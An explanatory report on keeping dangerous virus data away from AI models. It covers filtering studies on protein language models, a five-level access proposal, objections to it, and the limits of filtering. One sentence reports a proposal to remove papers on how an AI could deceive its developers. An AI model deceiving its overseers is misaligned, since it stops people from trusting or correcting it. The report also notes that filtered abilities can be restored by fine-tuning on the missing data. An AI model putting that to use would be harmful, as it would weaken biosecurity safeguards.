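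AISI, the University of Oxford and others have since measured the effect of such omissions more systematically. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. Models trained without viral proteins gained only 36% of the usual improvement from scaling up on viruses, but 99% of it on everything else. However, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

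Omitting the data was a weak safeguard against someone who had a copy of the model, the missing data and modest computing resources. This undermines an argument for open release. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could publish a model's parameters. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may also be necessary to control access to the models or to the data. They see some promise in controlling data, because their models mostly did not learn enough from other virus families to do well on a family that was missing from the training data.

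Withholding dangerous data is no longer an issue only for specialised models. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (November 2026), Tu gave chatbots the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 predicted it better than any open protein model in the comparison, while other companies' chatbots showed no sign of the ability. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on large numbers of protein sequences. The main test used bacterial proteins, so it gives little evidence about whether the training data included viral ones.

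### Proposals to control access by tiers

Filtering depends on each developer's judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous data before it reaches developers, and they propose five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
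| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

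In a secure environment, researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and someone checks the results before release. OpenSAFELY already does this with health records in England. Training a large AI model this way would take far more computing power than such systems normally provide, so under the proposal, the US Congress would pay for a shared facility.

The rules would cover only newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. These provisions respond to complaints about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees can take months to decide who may use individual patients' genetic data. Under the proposal, the NIH would start with its own rules if Congress is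 slow to act.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), published in *Science*, makes the case for data controls. More than 100 researchers have endorsed such controls, following a conference that marked 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also supports tiered access for the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years. She considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a broader range. A memo published by EBRC (2026), a consortium for engineering biology, argues that tiered access would let the government open up data that would otherwise be unsafe to combine.

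The main practical objection is that restrictions could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but warns that data sharing matters most at the start of an outbreak, and asks for fast exceptions. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That may still be too late for the first weeks, when nobody knows whether a few unusual cases will become a significant outbreak. An automatic exception whenever a laboratory reported an unknown virus would be quicker, but it would also release data on viruses that never spread.

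Another objection is that the restrictions could cover too much data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that preventing one harmful use may require excluding large amounts of data, while the most competitive models train on everything available. Well-curated biological data is already scarce outside a few areas such as protein structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarizes part of that report.

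No government or major biological database appears to have adopted the five levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (February 2026) reported that developers still had no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so those who leave out virus data are making their best guess. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026) has a section on governing biological data and an appendix on legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

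International agreement would also be needed, because a dataset published in one country is available everywhere. The United States could still make a difference alone, since it produces most of the data in the higher tiers, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a March 2026 interview with two of the proposal's authors.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes controls on the tools as well. Controls on data would become more important if AI agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions, and AISI has begun to test whether they can.

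### What withholding data can't prevent

A filtered model can still use information it receives while answering a question. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore gives less protection when the information is easy to find, although a person could often find such information without a model. A company that runs its own model could leave dangerous knowledge out of it and let only trusted scientists use the model with a restricted library containing that knowledge.

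Models can also pick up skills from material that looks harmless. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. The tiers have a similar problem, because they are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to acquire the most worrying skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone, and that the tiers would need revising if these predictions are accurate enough.

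Filtering and access control cannot recall data that people have already copied, so new restrictions would do little about the risks from existing data. They could still matter if future experiments produce much more informative data than anything now public.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering is more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs specific facts from a small number of documents to answer a question about virology, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. Chen and colleagues nevertheless propose removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers, hoping to make models less able and less inclined to deceive, though their experiment did not test this.

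Withholding data also makes defence harder. A model that can't predict how a virus will mutate is less useful to someone designing a vaccine against the next variant. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. Tiered access would reduce this problem by letting approved researchers train models on the data, whereas a public model trained without it has the same gaps for every user.

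*Position* (2026) points out that a government or company could use the same filters to censor historical events or political views in training data, and that altering public data could affect other developers' models without their knowledge. Current secrecy about filtering makes such abuse hard to detect. Publishing what a filter is meant to remove would make it easier to notice.

### No connection to the price of personal data

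The market price of personal data does not affect the reasons for withholding dangerous data from models. If the resale price of a home address fell to zero, a model would still learn as much from a paper about a dangerous virus. Many of the virus sequences used to train biological models are already free to download.

O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of assembling good data could hold back people who want to restore a missing skill to a model. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000. But that money paid for experts' time, so advertisers' demand for consumer profiles doesn't affect the cost.
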